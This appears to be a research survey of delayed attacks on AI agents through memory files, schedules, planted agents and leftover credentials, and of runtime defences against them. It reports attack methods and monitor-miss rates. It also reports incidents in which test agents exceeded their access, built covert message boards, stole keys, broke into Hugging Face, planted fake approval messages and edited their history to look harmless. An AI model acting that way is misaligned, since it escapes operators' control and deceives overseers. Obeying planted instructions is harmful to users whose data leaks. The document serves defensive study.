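The results were stable because the instruction sits in a file that nobody changes, and each round starts a fresh agent that reads the same file and receives the same message. Xu and colleagues also set the models to give the most repeatable answers they could, so the five rounds were close to running one experiment five times. The rounds show that a stored instruction doesn't wear off by itself. But five wake-ups cover only about two and a half hours at the default timer setting, so the test doesn't show what happens over several weeks, when the memory file fills up with other notes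 and the user's work changes.

Whether an agent carries out instructions planted in its memory depends heavily on what the user asks for next. In a further test, Xu and colleagues planted the instructions once and then gave copies of the same agent four different follow-up requests. Qwen3 carried out 16 of its 28 stored instructions when the user repeated the original request and 15 when the user reworded it. It carried out none when the user asked for something else in the same field or something unrelated. GLM-5, which had only six stored instructions, also carried out none after either of those two requests. The main memory results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a user would typically see. This pattern also means that an instruction can go unused for months and then take effect when the user returns to the relevant job.

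This reassurance doesn't apply to the scheduled attacks, which need no request from the user. Xu and colleagues found that these attacks succeeded most often in travel booking (86.7% across the five models) and price tracking (60.0%), where people might well want an agent to keep checking something in the background. Each scenario had only two or three scheduled tasks, so this ranking is tentative.

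### Three defences that rely on text

Xu and colleagues tried three defences on Qwen3, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each works by giving the model extra text to read.

The first adds safety principles to the agent's standing instructions, including that only an explicit request from the user can justify a change affecting future sessions. With these principles, GLM-5 stored one scheduled instruction instead of 12, and Claude stored none of either kind. But Claude's score on the users' own tasks fell from 87.9% to 78.6%. Memory attacks on Qwen3 succeeded more often with the principles, in 72.2% of tasks instead of 52.8%, although the sample is small.

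The second defence is to tell the agent that it may inspect its memory file and task list, and refuse, edit or delete what it finds there. None of the three models edited or deleted an entry in any of the five later rounds. Planting did fall, for example from 93.3% to 70.0% on Qwen3's scheduled tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to agents declining the instruction when they first read it.

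The agents may have deleted nothing partly because of how this defence was worded. The same text told them to follow what the files contained and left them to judge when an exception was necessary. It didn't tell them to compare each entry with what the user had asked for, which would be a stronger test. An agent in a fresh session would also struggle to make that comparison, because the file doesn't record whether an entry came from the user or from an email.

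The third defence changes the runtime to label the contents of either file, whenever the model reads it, as untrusted data that the model should not treat as instructions. The success rate across both kinds of delayed attack fell from 66.7% to 48.5% with Qwen3, from 24.2% to 12.1% with GLM-5, and from 16.7% to 3.0% with Claude. Nearly all of the drop came from the models planting instructions less often. Qwen3 and Claude still carried out stored instructions about as often as before. GLM-5 did so less often on the scheduled tasks, but a rerun without the label showed a similar drop.

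It isn't clear why labelling stored text would reduce planting. The runtime doesn't label empty files, and the files apparently start out empty, so there would often have been nothing to label in the planting session. Some of the difference may be variation between runs, because Qwen3 without any defence stored 24 of the 36 memory instructions in the main test and 28 in the follow-up test.

All three defences reach the model as text alongside the planted instruction, so they work only if the model follows them rather than that instruction. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend limits that the runtime enforces regardless of the model's input, such as holding back changes to persistent files or restricting where the agent can send data.

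### The same attacks on a second runtime

To find out how much depended on Nanobot, Xu and colleagues repeated the 36 memory tasks on Hermes, a larger open-source runtime. They used four of the five models, leaving out Gemini because its response times varied too much. Attacks succeeded less often with every model, but none of the four was immune:

| Model | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52.8% | 27.8% |
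| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| GLM-5 | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 2.8% |

Hermes's own protections don't explain the improvement. Its scanner for suspicious memory entries flagged none of the 89 files that contained the attacks, and its periodic review of the agent's memory never removed or replaced anything. Xu and colleagues think the models behaved more cautiously on Hermes, which gives them a larger set of tools. That is plausible, but the experiment changed the whole runtime at once, so it can't isolate the cause.

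With some models, Hermes agents acted on their stored instructions less often in later rounds. Qwen3 carried out 67% of its stored instructions in the first round and 33% in the fifth, and GLM-5 went from 22% to none. The agents had found the output of earlier rounds in their folders and concluded the job was already done. The planted note was still in the memory file, so an agent that has stopped misbehaving may start again if someone deletes the old output.

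The two runtimes are not fully independent, because the test version of Nanobot already used Hermes to run its tools. Xu and colleagues also left the scheduled attacks out of this comparison. Hermes starts a separate agent for each scheduled job, so those attacks would have needed rewriting.

### Limits of the benchmark

Every tool in CarryoverBench is a stand-in that sends no real email and moves no real money. This makes the tests safe to run, but attacks may succeed more often than they would in practice, where they might meet obstacles such as a bank's fraud check or a company's block on outside recipients. The checking program can also miss attacks that worked, because it detects only the addresses on its list and, for data theft, looks for them only in certain fields. Xu and colleagues recommend using the scores to compare models, not to estimate how vulnerable each one is.

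Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so planting rates could be quite different today. Persistence has little to do with the model, because it comes from the runtime saving a file and reading it back in the next session. Extra reasoning may help with part of the problem. When Xu and colleagues turned on Qwen3's reasoning mode, the model stored fewer instructions and carried out fewer of those in its memory, but it still carried out nearly all the scheduled ones.

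### False memories planted by a single email

GPT-5.4's low planting rate in CarryoverBench may owe as much to the attacks as to the model. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write the attack emails. Their system, MemGhost, tries to plant a false fact or preference in a personal agent's memory with a single email. An attack counts as a success only if the agent saves the false memory, gives the user no hint of it, and later behaves differently because of it. In 56 test cases where the agent checked mail in the background, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 71.4% on an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and ran on Sonnet 4.6. Five simpler, hand-written attacks never succeeded against either model.

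This complicates another finding from CarryoverBench, that the choice of model mattered far more than the wording of the attack. Xu and colleagues tested eight wordings, all written by people, on a single travel-booking task. A low planting rate against such attacks is weak evidence that an agent would resist an attacker who can practise on a copy of it first.

Zhang and colleagues also tested existing defences. A filter on incoming email missed 91.6% of the attacks, and a monitor that read the full record of the agent's actions missed 93.5% on OpenClaw and 40.4% on the Claude-based agent. Attacks were exposed much more often when users who were present asked the agent to list what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, this reduced the attack's success rate from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so someone would have had to read the list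 and remove the entry, which nobody is there to do when the agent works in the background.

The success rates are probably higher than they would be in real use. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which the false memory, placed directly in the agent's files, changed how GPT-5.4 behaved. The 56 test cases come from those 108, which makes the last of the three conditions easier to meet. The tests also begin with the email already in the inbox, past any spam filter that might have blocked it. They don't cover what happens to a false memory over weeks of use.

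### AgentForger: a link that created an agent

In June 2026 security researchers found a flaw in ChatGPT that let an outsider plant an entire agent in a company's account. The flaw involved Workspace Agents, a feature that lets business customers create agents by describing what they want. An AI builder sets up the agent, connects it to services such as Outlook, Slack or Google Drive, and can schedule it. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), actions that change something, such as sending an email, need a person's approval by default, but whoever builds the agent can alter this.

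Zenity Labs, the research group of the security company Zenity, found that a link to ChatGPT's own website could carry instructions for the builder. If a signed-in employee clicked the link, the builder followed the instructions immediately, without asking for confirmation. The attack worked only if the employee had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service to ChatGPT. Zenity Labs named the flaw AgentForger because it resembles cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link makes a user's browser take an action the user didn't intend.

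After the click, the following remained in the company's account:

- a live agent, with standing instructions that the outsider had written
- the agent's access to the services that the employee had already connected
- a setting that let it act in Outlook without asking for approval
- several recurring schedules, which together ran it every five minutes

The employee could close the browser tab and never open ChatGPT again without affecting any of these. On each run, the agent checked the employee's mailbox for new tasks from the outsider, carried them out and emailed back the results. The agent was more flexible than a forwarding rule, which can only repeat one preset action, because the outsider could first find out what the company had and then decide what to take.

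In their demonstrations, the researchers had the agent map the organisation's staff, projects and chat channels. It then found a board presentation, a file of employees' pay, and passwords that people had posted in Slack. It also sent colleagues a phishing message from the employee's Teams account. Zenity's press release, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), reports a dozen such scenarios.

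In the plant-and-trigger formula, planting depended on an employee clicking a link, and triggering happened on a schedule. No model in the chain had a good chance to detect the problem. The builder was doing its usual job on a request that appeared to come from the employee, and the finished agent was following its own standing instructions. The approval step could have stopped the agent from sending anything, but the instructions that created the agent could also switch that step off.

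The agent looked legitimate because the company's own tool had built it from a standard template in a real employee's session, and it acted under that employee's identity. It used connections that the employee had approved earlier, so no new consent screen appeared. According to Zenity, a security team would see a trusted user who seems to have built a helpful agent, followed by activity that "reads like normal work".

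SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* seems to go too far in calling the agent "completely invisible to the victim organization". OpenAI says administrators of its Enterprise and Edu plans can retrieve every agent's full configuration and a log of every change to it. Anyone who opened this agent's configuration would have found an outsider's email address and a five-minute schedule, but they would have needed a reason to look.

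Zenity Labs reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity made the case public on 23 July. Neither Zenity nor TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (2026) reports any evidence that criminals had found or used the flaw.

Most of the detail comes from Zenity, which used the case to advertise its security software for AI agents. Its broader claims, such as that existing security tools could not have detected the attack, therefore deserve some caution. The evidence for the flaw itself is stronger, since OpenAI accepted the report within a day and changed the product. The change stops outsiders from creating agents this way, but it would not by itself delete an agent already planted, which would keep running on its schedule until somebody found it.

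## How misaligned agents have used leftover state

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing left notes, accounts and keys in one of its internal services, and later agents found and used them. No outsider was involved, unlike in the attacks described so far. Some of the agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Most of the dates and figures here come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also investigated, with help from a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned, nearly all from 7 to 13 July.

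### Notes in a shared package service

The service was Artifactory, a program from JFrog that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install packages without connecting to the internet. Many of the agents used the same Artifactory credentials, which let them read and write files. Artifactory also doesn't hide one user's activity from another.

The first file that OpenAI can trace to an agent dates from 20 April. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board, although nobody had intended to build one. The agents could create it with the credentials they had been given, without exploiting a security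 flaw.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. On 26 June they used another flaw to gain administrator rights, then created two user accounts with those rights. Such accounts don't depend on the run that created them, and the agents were already sharing credentials on the board. The agents also installed plugins, scripts that add functions to Artifactory, which let them run commands inside it.

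### The first clean-up

People at OpenAI noticed parts of this several times. An internal team saw activity on the message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents were so active that the service became unavailable. Responders then found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories (the sections where Artifactory keeps packages), the plugins and related settings changes.

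They responded much as they would have to a human intruder, taking the service offline, preserving its storage and revoking the agents' credentials. On 6 July they brought a fresh copy online without the shared credentials and with the route to administrator rights blocked. OpenAI told METR that the switch erased every message on the old board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, an agent made the first entry on a new board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July. This time the agents wrote their messages in folder names rather than files. METR dates the first message intended for other agents on this board to about 23:00. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

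The clean-up had erased the notes and closed one route to administrator rights, but METR found that agents could post to the board without those rights, using only the minimal permissions for installing packages, which they needed for their work. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board at the time and did not see why communication between agents mattered. If they had asked what the agents were using the notes for, they might have checked for new ones when testing restarted.

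### What the agents used the board for

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents' containers sometimes reset, which wiped their recent memory but left their notes on the board. METR reports that agents seem to have begun saving backups there for this reason. About ten hours after the main board began, the agent that started it handed over its work by posting a file of its findings there for a newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent went on to direct hundreds of others.

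The first agent also passed on a mistake in its handover. The agents had concluded from a published paper about the tests that the scoring system would check how they had obtained each answer, and the first agent told its successor this as a fact. OpenAI was not running any such check, but agents spent days looking for ways around it.

Agents also used the board to ask questions, offer help and assign work. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR counted 429 signed messages by the end of that day, but found that one agent had apparently acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature. Many of the most important agents had stopped running early on 12 July, but a later group still found the board after 13 July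 and adopted the signing practice.

Agents also posted credentials on the board, so agents in later tests could use them without having to find or steal them again. On 10 July an agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that it had found in a public dataset. The next day, agents posted credentials for Hugging Face's own systems, and an agent in a separate test run reused one.

Some of the leftover state was outside OpenAI. The agents kept credentials and files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also left a program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

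### Keys in a cache and the second clean-up

Also on 13 July, agents broke into the rebuilt Artifactory and took its signing key. The service uses this key to mark login tokens as genuine, so anyone with it can make an administrator token the service will accept.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material left from the earlier activity. It was in Artifactory's cache, where anyone could read it without signing in. The agents also found code for making tokens and what they needed to decrypt the key material. They made a new administrator token and got back in. OpenAI points out that these agents didn't need to keep a hidden program in place, because they could create new credentials at any time.

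The access key in the shared note from the invoice example carries the same risk on a smaller scale. Another agent can find a key after the agent that left it has stopped running, even if the two never communicate and have different purposes. Deleting the administrator accounts would not have ended the access that the signing key gave while that key still worked.

A monitoring alert about unusual activity on 19 July led to the second clean-up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also shut down six pods, which are groups of containers running on a cluster of machines.

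The second clean-up went much further than the first. OpenAI stopped the tests, began rebuilding the compromised cluster and its storage, and eventually removed Artifactory from the agents' environment. It also arranged to preserve and then remove the publicly accessible files at Organization 1. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in the preserved files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. This exchange helped both companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

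### What training had taught the models

Agents running an internal research model started the new board on 8 July. OpenAI had trained that model while the old board existed, and rebuilding Artifactory could not undo anything the model had learned during that time.

OpenAI later reviewed records from the model's training and found that agents had written notes into shared systems, often as memory or to test something. Other agents that found the notes sometimes concluded that they could collaborate, and training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with agents that weren't meant to have it, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool and probably made the idea of using Artifactory as a message board more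 obvious.

The clean-up therefore had to include the models. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on this family of models and locked away the weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned. It found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A company that uses an agent through a SaaS product can delete what the agent left in its accounts, but only the provider can withdraw or retrain the model.

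It isn't clear how much the training mattered. It may have made the idea of a board more likely to occur to an agent, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary. In the reasoning that METR quotes, the agent that started the main board seems to have worked out the idea itself. It discovered that it could create folders, noticed that other agents were using the same service, and realised they could read the folder names. It did not mention the board from May and June, and the agents in May had no earlier board to copy.

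### How far the OpenAI case applies elsewhere

Artifactory was an internal service, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The tests asked agents to break into software, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The lasting accounts and the plugins depended on administrator access, which an agent doing routine work, such as summarising invoices, should not have. The agents got the signing key by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, then used the key to regain administrator access.

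The message board is more relevant to ordinary business software, because it required only permission to write somewhere other agents would read. A shared note, a chat channel or the comments on a support ticket could serve the same purpose.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to the agents' attempts to solve their test tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal evaluations, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR also attributes the attack to the agents' efforts to pass the tests, but it thinks they were mainly looking for information about the scoring, whereas OpenAI emphasises their search for solutions. Neither explanation requires an agent to have planned anything beyond the tests.

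METR did not investigate the training incidents in May or the events of 19 July, so the account of how agents reused the key comes from OpenAI alone. For most of the records, METR had to rely on a reading by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and it warns that the model may have made mistakes or misled it in ways METR did not catch.

### Accounts left on GitHub

A second incident occurred in late July, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

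One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and other things it had created, and later agents found and used them.

*When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, Chaos Labs' summary of AISI's technical report, describes a run in which Mythos 5 created 145 repositories and four organisations on GitHub and left an access token where anyone could read it. Agents in separate runs found the token, took control of the same account and began using a shared repository as a message board. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol, a different company's model, also recovered the token and used the account, although nobody had connected the two models.

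One agent also left false information for others. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from the technical report that includes a fake automated message, written for the next AI agent to read. In it, the agent claimed that someone had approved a code change and that the change was ready to merge. This resembles the delayed attacks described earlier, except that an agent wrote the text instead of an outsider. Willison doesn't mention any agent that acted on the message.

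According to AISI, after someone publicly challenged an agent's code, the agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that reviewed the incident for company lawyers, concludes that a repository's history may not be a complete record if the agent under investigation can change how that history appears. Investigators who rely on what an agent left behind may need a separate log that the agent can't edit.

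This case resembles ordinary SaaS more than OpenAI's does, because the accounts and files were on a public service that AISI didn't control, and it had to work with GitHub to remove them. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. But agents also took unauthorised actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

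### Whether an agent would plant state for its own later use

In both incidents, the agents left some of this state on purpose, to solve test tasks or to help other agents solve theirs. Neither incident shows an agent leaving a setting or credential behind during routine office work so that it, or a later agent, could do something its operators didn't want.

The closest precedent comes from OpenAI's tests. Agents were trying to learn how the scoring worked, but each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer. Some therefore left small programs that would send information to the message board when scoring began. An agent that did this gained nothing and risked failing its own task. One wrote in its reasoning that it would not see the result, but that leaving the program would be altruistic. Several of these programs worked. As in a delayed attack, the agents planted code that a later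 event triggered, but no outsider was involved.

Agents also tried to make leftover state last. METR describes two agents that apparently agreed to watch each other's altered files in Artifactory's cache and restore any that disappeared, so that the files would survive if one of the agents crashed. Such files were meant to swap the programs that the agents had been told to attack for easier ones. OpenAI confirmed that agents had substituted a file in the cache, but found no evidence that any other run had loaded it.

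There is also a general reason to expect deliberate planting. An agent may lose its working memory when a session ends. If it has an aim that extends beyond the session, saving something in an outside system is one of the few ways to carry that aim forward, and it often needs only ordinary permissions. This would apply to almost any long-term aim, including a harmless one. But the argument depends on the agent having such an aim, and the two incidents provide no clear evidence of one.

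The agents' recorded reasoning is some evidence that they weren't trying to keep access for months. METR found that they often thought about how to get past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. An agent trying to keep long-term access would have more reason to think about the people who might find it. This is only moderately reassuring, because METR's automated searches could have missed examples. The agents didn't report one another's misconduct to people, and METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

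Leaving state behind also increases an agent's risk of being caught. In early July, OpenAI's responders learned from the unauthorised account and plugins that someone had gained administrator control. An agent that wanted to avoid attention might do better to leave nothing. This risk is lower in ordinary business accounts, where leftover state can look as normal as the forwarding rule in the invoice example.

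Both incidents include an agent that used access left behind by a different model. The agent that left the access didn't need to know who would find it, but it couldn't control whether the finder, which could have a different task, used it as intended.

Normal working conditions probably make deliberate planting less likely. Most office tasks are possible, so an agent has less reason to look for a workaround. OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during these tests could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. But that figure covers break-ins, and an agent can create a mail rule or save a key without breaking into anything, so the same safeguards might be much less effective against planting.

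These incidents leave little doubt that some agents can plant state for later use, but they don't show how often an agent doing routine work would have a reason to. A direct test could build on the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, which starts a fresh agent with the files an earlier one left. Researchers would remove the outsider's message, give the agent office tasks that it could complete, and count the settings and credentials it left behind unnecessarily. They would then check whether agents in later sessions looked for these and what they did with them.

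The results would still be hard to interpret, because an agent might save a key for convenience. To separate the explanations, researchers could tell some of the agents that no later session would have access to the account. If these agents left as many keys as the others, carelessness would be the more likely explanation. If they left far fewer, the researchers would know that the others had left keys with later sessions in mind, but would still have to find out what they wanted those sessions to do.

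## Limiting what an agent can leave behind

Each leftover object in the invoice example began as one tool call. When the agent makes that call, a company can refuse to create the object, restrict where it sends data, give it an end date or ask a person first. If the object runs on a provider's servers, the agent's own software has no control over it after that point. Outlook, for example, applies a forwarding rule without involving the agent again.

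### Refusing whole classes of object

Some settings make an object useless no matter who creates it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes baseline security settings for federal civilian agencies that use Microsoft's Exchange Online. One of them, MS.EXO.1.1v2, is to disable automatic forwarding to external domains, because intruders can use forwarding to keep access to a victim's mail. With external forwarding disabled, the agent might still have created its forwarding rule, but the rule would not have sent any invoices outside the company. The setting works equally well against a hijacked agent, a misaligned one and a human intruder, and nobody has to recognise the malicious email.

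Blocking external forwarding inconveniences people with a good reason to forward mail, such as a manager with an outside bookkeeper. CISA allows exceptions for specific domains that an agency has approved. Forwarding within the organisation still works, so an intruder who already controls a colleague's mailbox could forward mail there. The setting covers only mail forwarding, so a company has to decide separately about webhooks, outside shares and new OAuth grants. A ban suits settings and credentials that few employees need, since one that blocks ordinary work soon collects exceptions.

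### Permitted destinations

A list of permitted destinations lets the object exist but limits where it can send data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes "action constraints", which let the person building an agent restrict its emails to recipients at one domain, for example. A similar list for webhooks would have stopped the agent in the invoice example from using a temporary test address. Someone has to maintain the list, and a broad entry weakens it. Permitting the whole domain of a public automation service, for instance, would also allow every other customer's address there.

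An agent can also send the wrong data to a permitted recipient. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent is allowed to send files, so checking only the send request reveals nothing wrong.

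### Short-lived credentials and a separate identity

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes shortening the life of the agent's access. In its scheme, software works out which permissions a task needs, issues credentials for only those, and shuts the agent down when the task finishes or times out. A key that the agent had copied into a shared note would then soon stop working.

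The permissions may still be too broad. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that OAuth grants permission for a type of operation, such as transferring money, even when the user wanted one particular transfer. It proposes treating the user's request as permission for only the operations it requires. A provider can also tie a token to a secret key held by the agent's software, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it. But a hijacked agent still has the key, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that having the key doesn't prove the model chose a tool for an authorised purpose.

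Short-lived credentials fail in a more basic way, because most leftover objects don't need the credential once they exist. An agent with a five-minute token can create a forwarding rule that keeps working after the token expires. Short-lived credentials also don't suit the Monday summary, which needs to read the accounting system every week.

Giving the agent its own account limits what its settings can affect. A forwarding rule in the agent's own mailbox would forward only mail sent to the agent, and the agent's changes would appear in the logs under its own account instead of the manager's. OpenAI recommends a service account, which belongs to no individual, with access to only what the agent needs. The company then has another account to manage, and everyone who can run the agent may be able to use its access. A separate account also does little to limit the agent if the manager gives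 that account control over her mailbox settings.

### Automatic expiry

Expiry works even if nobody notices that an object exists. As an illustration, suppose a company's agents create 100 lasting objects a day. If nobody removes any, there are 36,500 after a year. If each one expires after 14 days, the number levels off near 1,400:

objects in place = objects created per day × days each one lasts = 100 × 14 = 1,400

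Renewals weaken this quickly. If people renew 5% of the objects indefinitely, the company has about 3,155 objects after a year. Of these, 1,330 are less than 14 days old and will expire, and people have renewed or will renew the other 1,825. This second group grows by five a day, so renewals should have an end date too.

A fixed end date is important because many credentials expire only after going unused. With an inactivity limit like that, a rule that forwards invoices would last as long as invoices kept arriving. Expiry also has to delete the rule or job itself, because a job whose credential has lapsed can start again when someone reconnects the account.

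Expiry limits how long the harm lasts but doesn't prevent it. The forwarding rule would still send out two weeks of invoices, and an agent on a five-minute schedule, like the one in AgentForger, would run 4,032 times in 14 days. Expiry would also stop the manager's Monday summaries after the second one. A reminder before the end date would prevent that, but in this example 100 objects expire every day, and each reminder would be another approval request.

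### Asking a person first

A company could require human approval for anything that will outlast the session. This can stop both a planted rule and a careless leftover if the approver reads the request and understands what the object will do. Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, makes such careful review less likely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after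 50 or more prompts.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than an ordinary-looking mail rule. The automated check might also do worse on mail rules, which this test doesn't cover.

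Better information helps people refuse harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen and asked each to judge six harmless and six harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
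| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether the summary helped further, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests after only a dozen decisions.

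Letting users set rules in advance reduces the number of prompts, but it may not improve the decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who approved every action separately, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and people had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

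*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 user reports about agents and files. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. A company that wants people to read requests to create lasting objects therefore has to keep other prompts to a minimum.

### OpenAI's controls for workspace agents

OpenAI documents several of these controls for Workspace Agents, the product where researchers found AgentForger. Administrators decide which roles can run, build and publish agents. For some apps, the builder can change the approval setting for writes from the default, "Always ask", to "Never ask", or choose a custom setting for particular actions.

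To add a schedule, the builder chooses a channel and a frequency, adds any extra instructions and selects "Add schedule". The documented steps don't include setting an end date or getting a second person's approval. Colleagues with edit access can change the agent's instructions and publish a new version, so a schedule that someone reviewed in March could be running different instructions in June.

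When another company system starts an agent, the agent's approval settings still control what it may write, according to OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026). The guide advises customers to auto-approve only low-risk writes and to require approval for sensitive ones until they have reviewed the workflow with the business owner.

An agent that always asks for approval can't finish a five a.m. task until someone is awake to respond, which gives its builder a reason to choose "Never ask". The builder also sets the agent's action constraints, so whoever controls the building process can loosen both the approval setting and the constraints. According to OpenAI's security overview, administrators can limit the values that app actions accept across the whole workspace. This is a stronger safeguard because a builder presumably can't lift those limits for one agent.

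### Provenance gates

Approval would be less of a burden if the software required it only when an outsider might have influenced the action. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes a way to do this for personal agents that run continuously, such as OpenClaw. In its main example, a stranger sends an email that recommends a daily "health check" and includes a web address. The agent saves a note about it. Days later, the owner asks for the health check from the email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the stranger's web address. OpenClaw's rule that only the owner can schedule jobs doesn't prevent this, because the owner did ask for the job.

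The gate works as follows:

1. When content arrives, the runtime tags it with the channel, person and device it came from. The owner has already chosen which combinations of person and device to trust.
2. Anything the agent makes from that content, such as a summary or a saved note, inherits its tags.
3. When the agent proposes an action with lasting or outside effects, the runtime collects the tags of everything the model has seen in the session. The model can't remove a tag by rewording the text.
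4. If every source is trusted, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the runtime blocks it, unless the owner has approved that exact action.
5. An approval covers one action with one set of details, expires, and works once. It arrives through a separate protected device, so the model can't issue it.

The decision rule is:

allow = known type of action AND complete record of sources AND (all sources trusted OR exact action approved)

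Ten checkpoints in the runtime apply this. Five record where content came from, for example when the agent writes or retrieves a memory. The other five decide whether to allow tool calls, shell commands, file writes, schedule changes, and outgoing messages. In the health-check example, the saved note carries the stranger's tag, so the gate blocks the new job. This level is called D2. A weaker level, D1, only shows the tags to the model and asks it to refuse. D3 adds a signed list of what each of the agent's add-on skills may do.

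Maloyan and Namiot prove that D2 allows an action only if all its sources are trusted or the owner has freshly approved that exact action. The proof needs seven assumptions: every read and write passes through a checkpoint, the model can't alter tags, the record of sources is complete, approvals come only through the protected channel, nobody can forge them, nobody can reuse them, and no two actions share a digital fingerprint in practice. The result then follows almost directly from the decision rule. The hard part is building a runtime that meets these assumptions, because the gate can't stop a skill that acts without passing a checkpoint.

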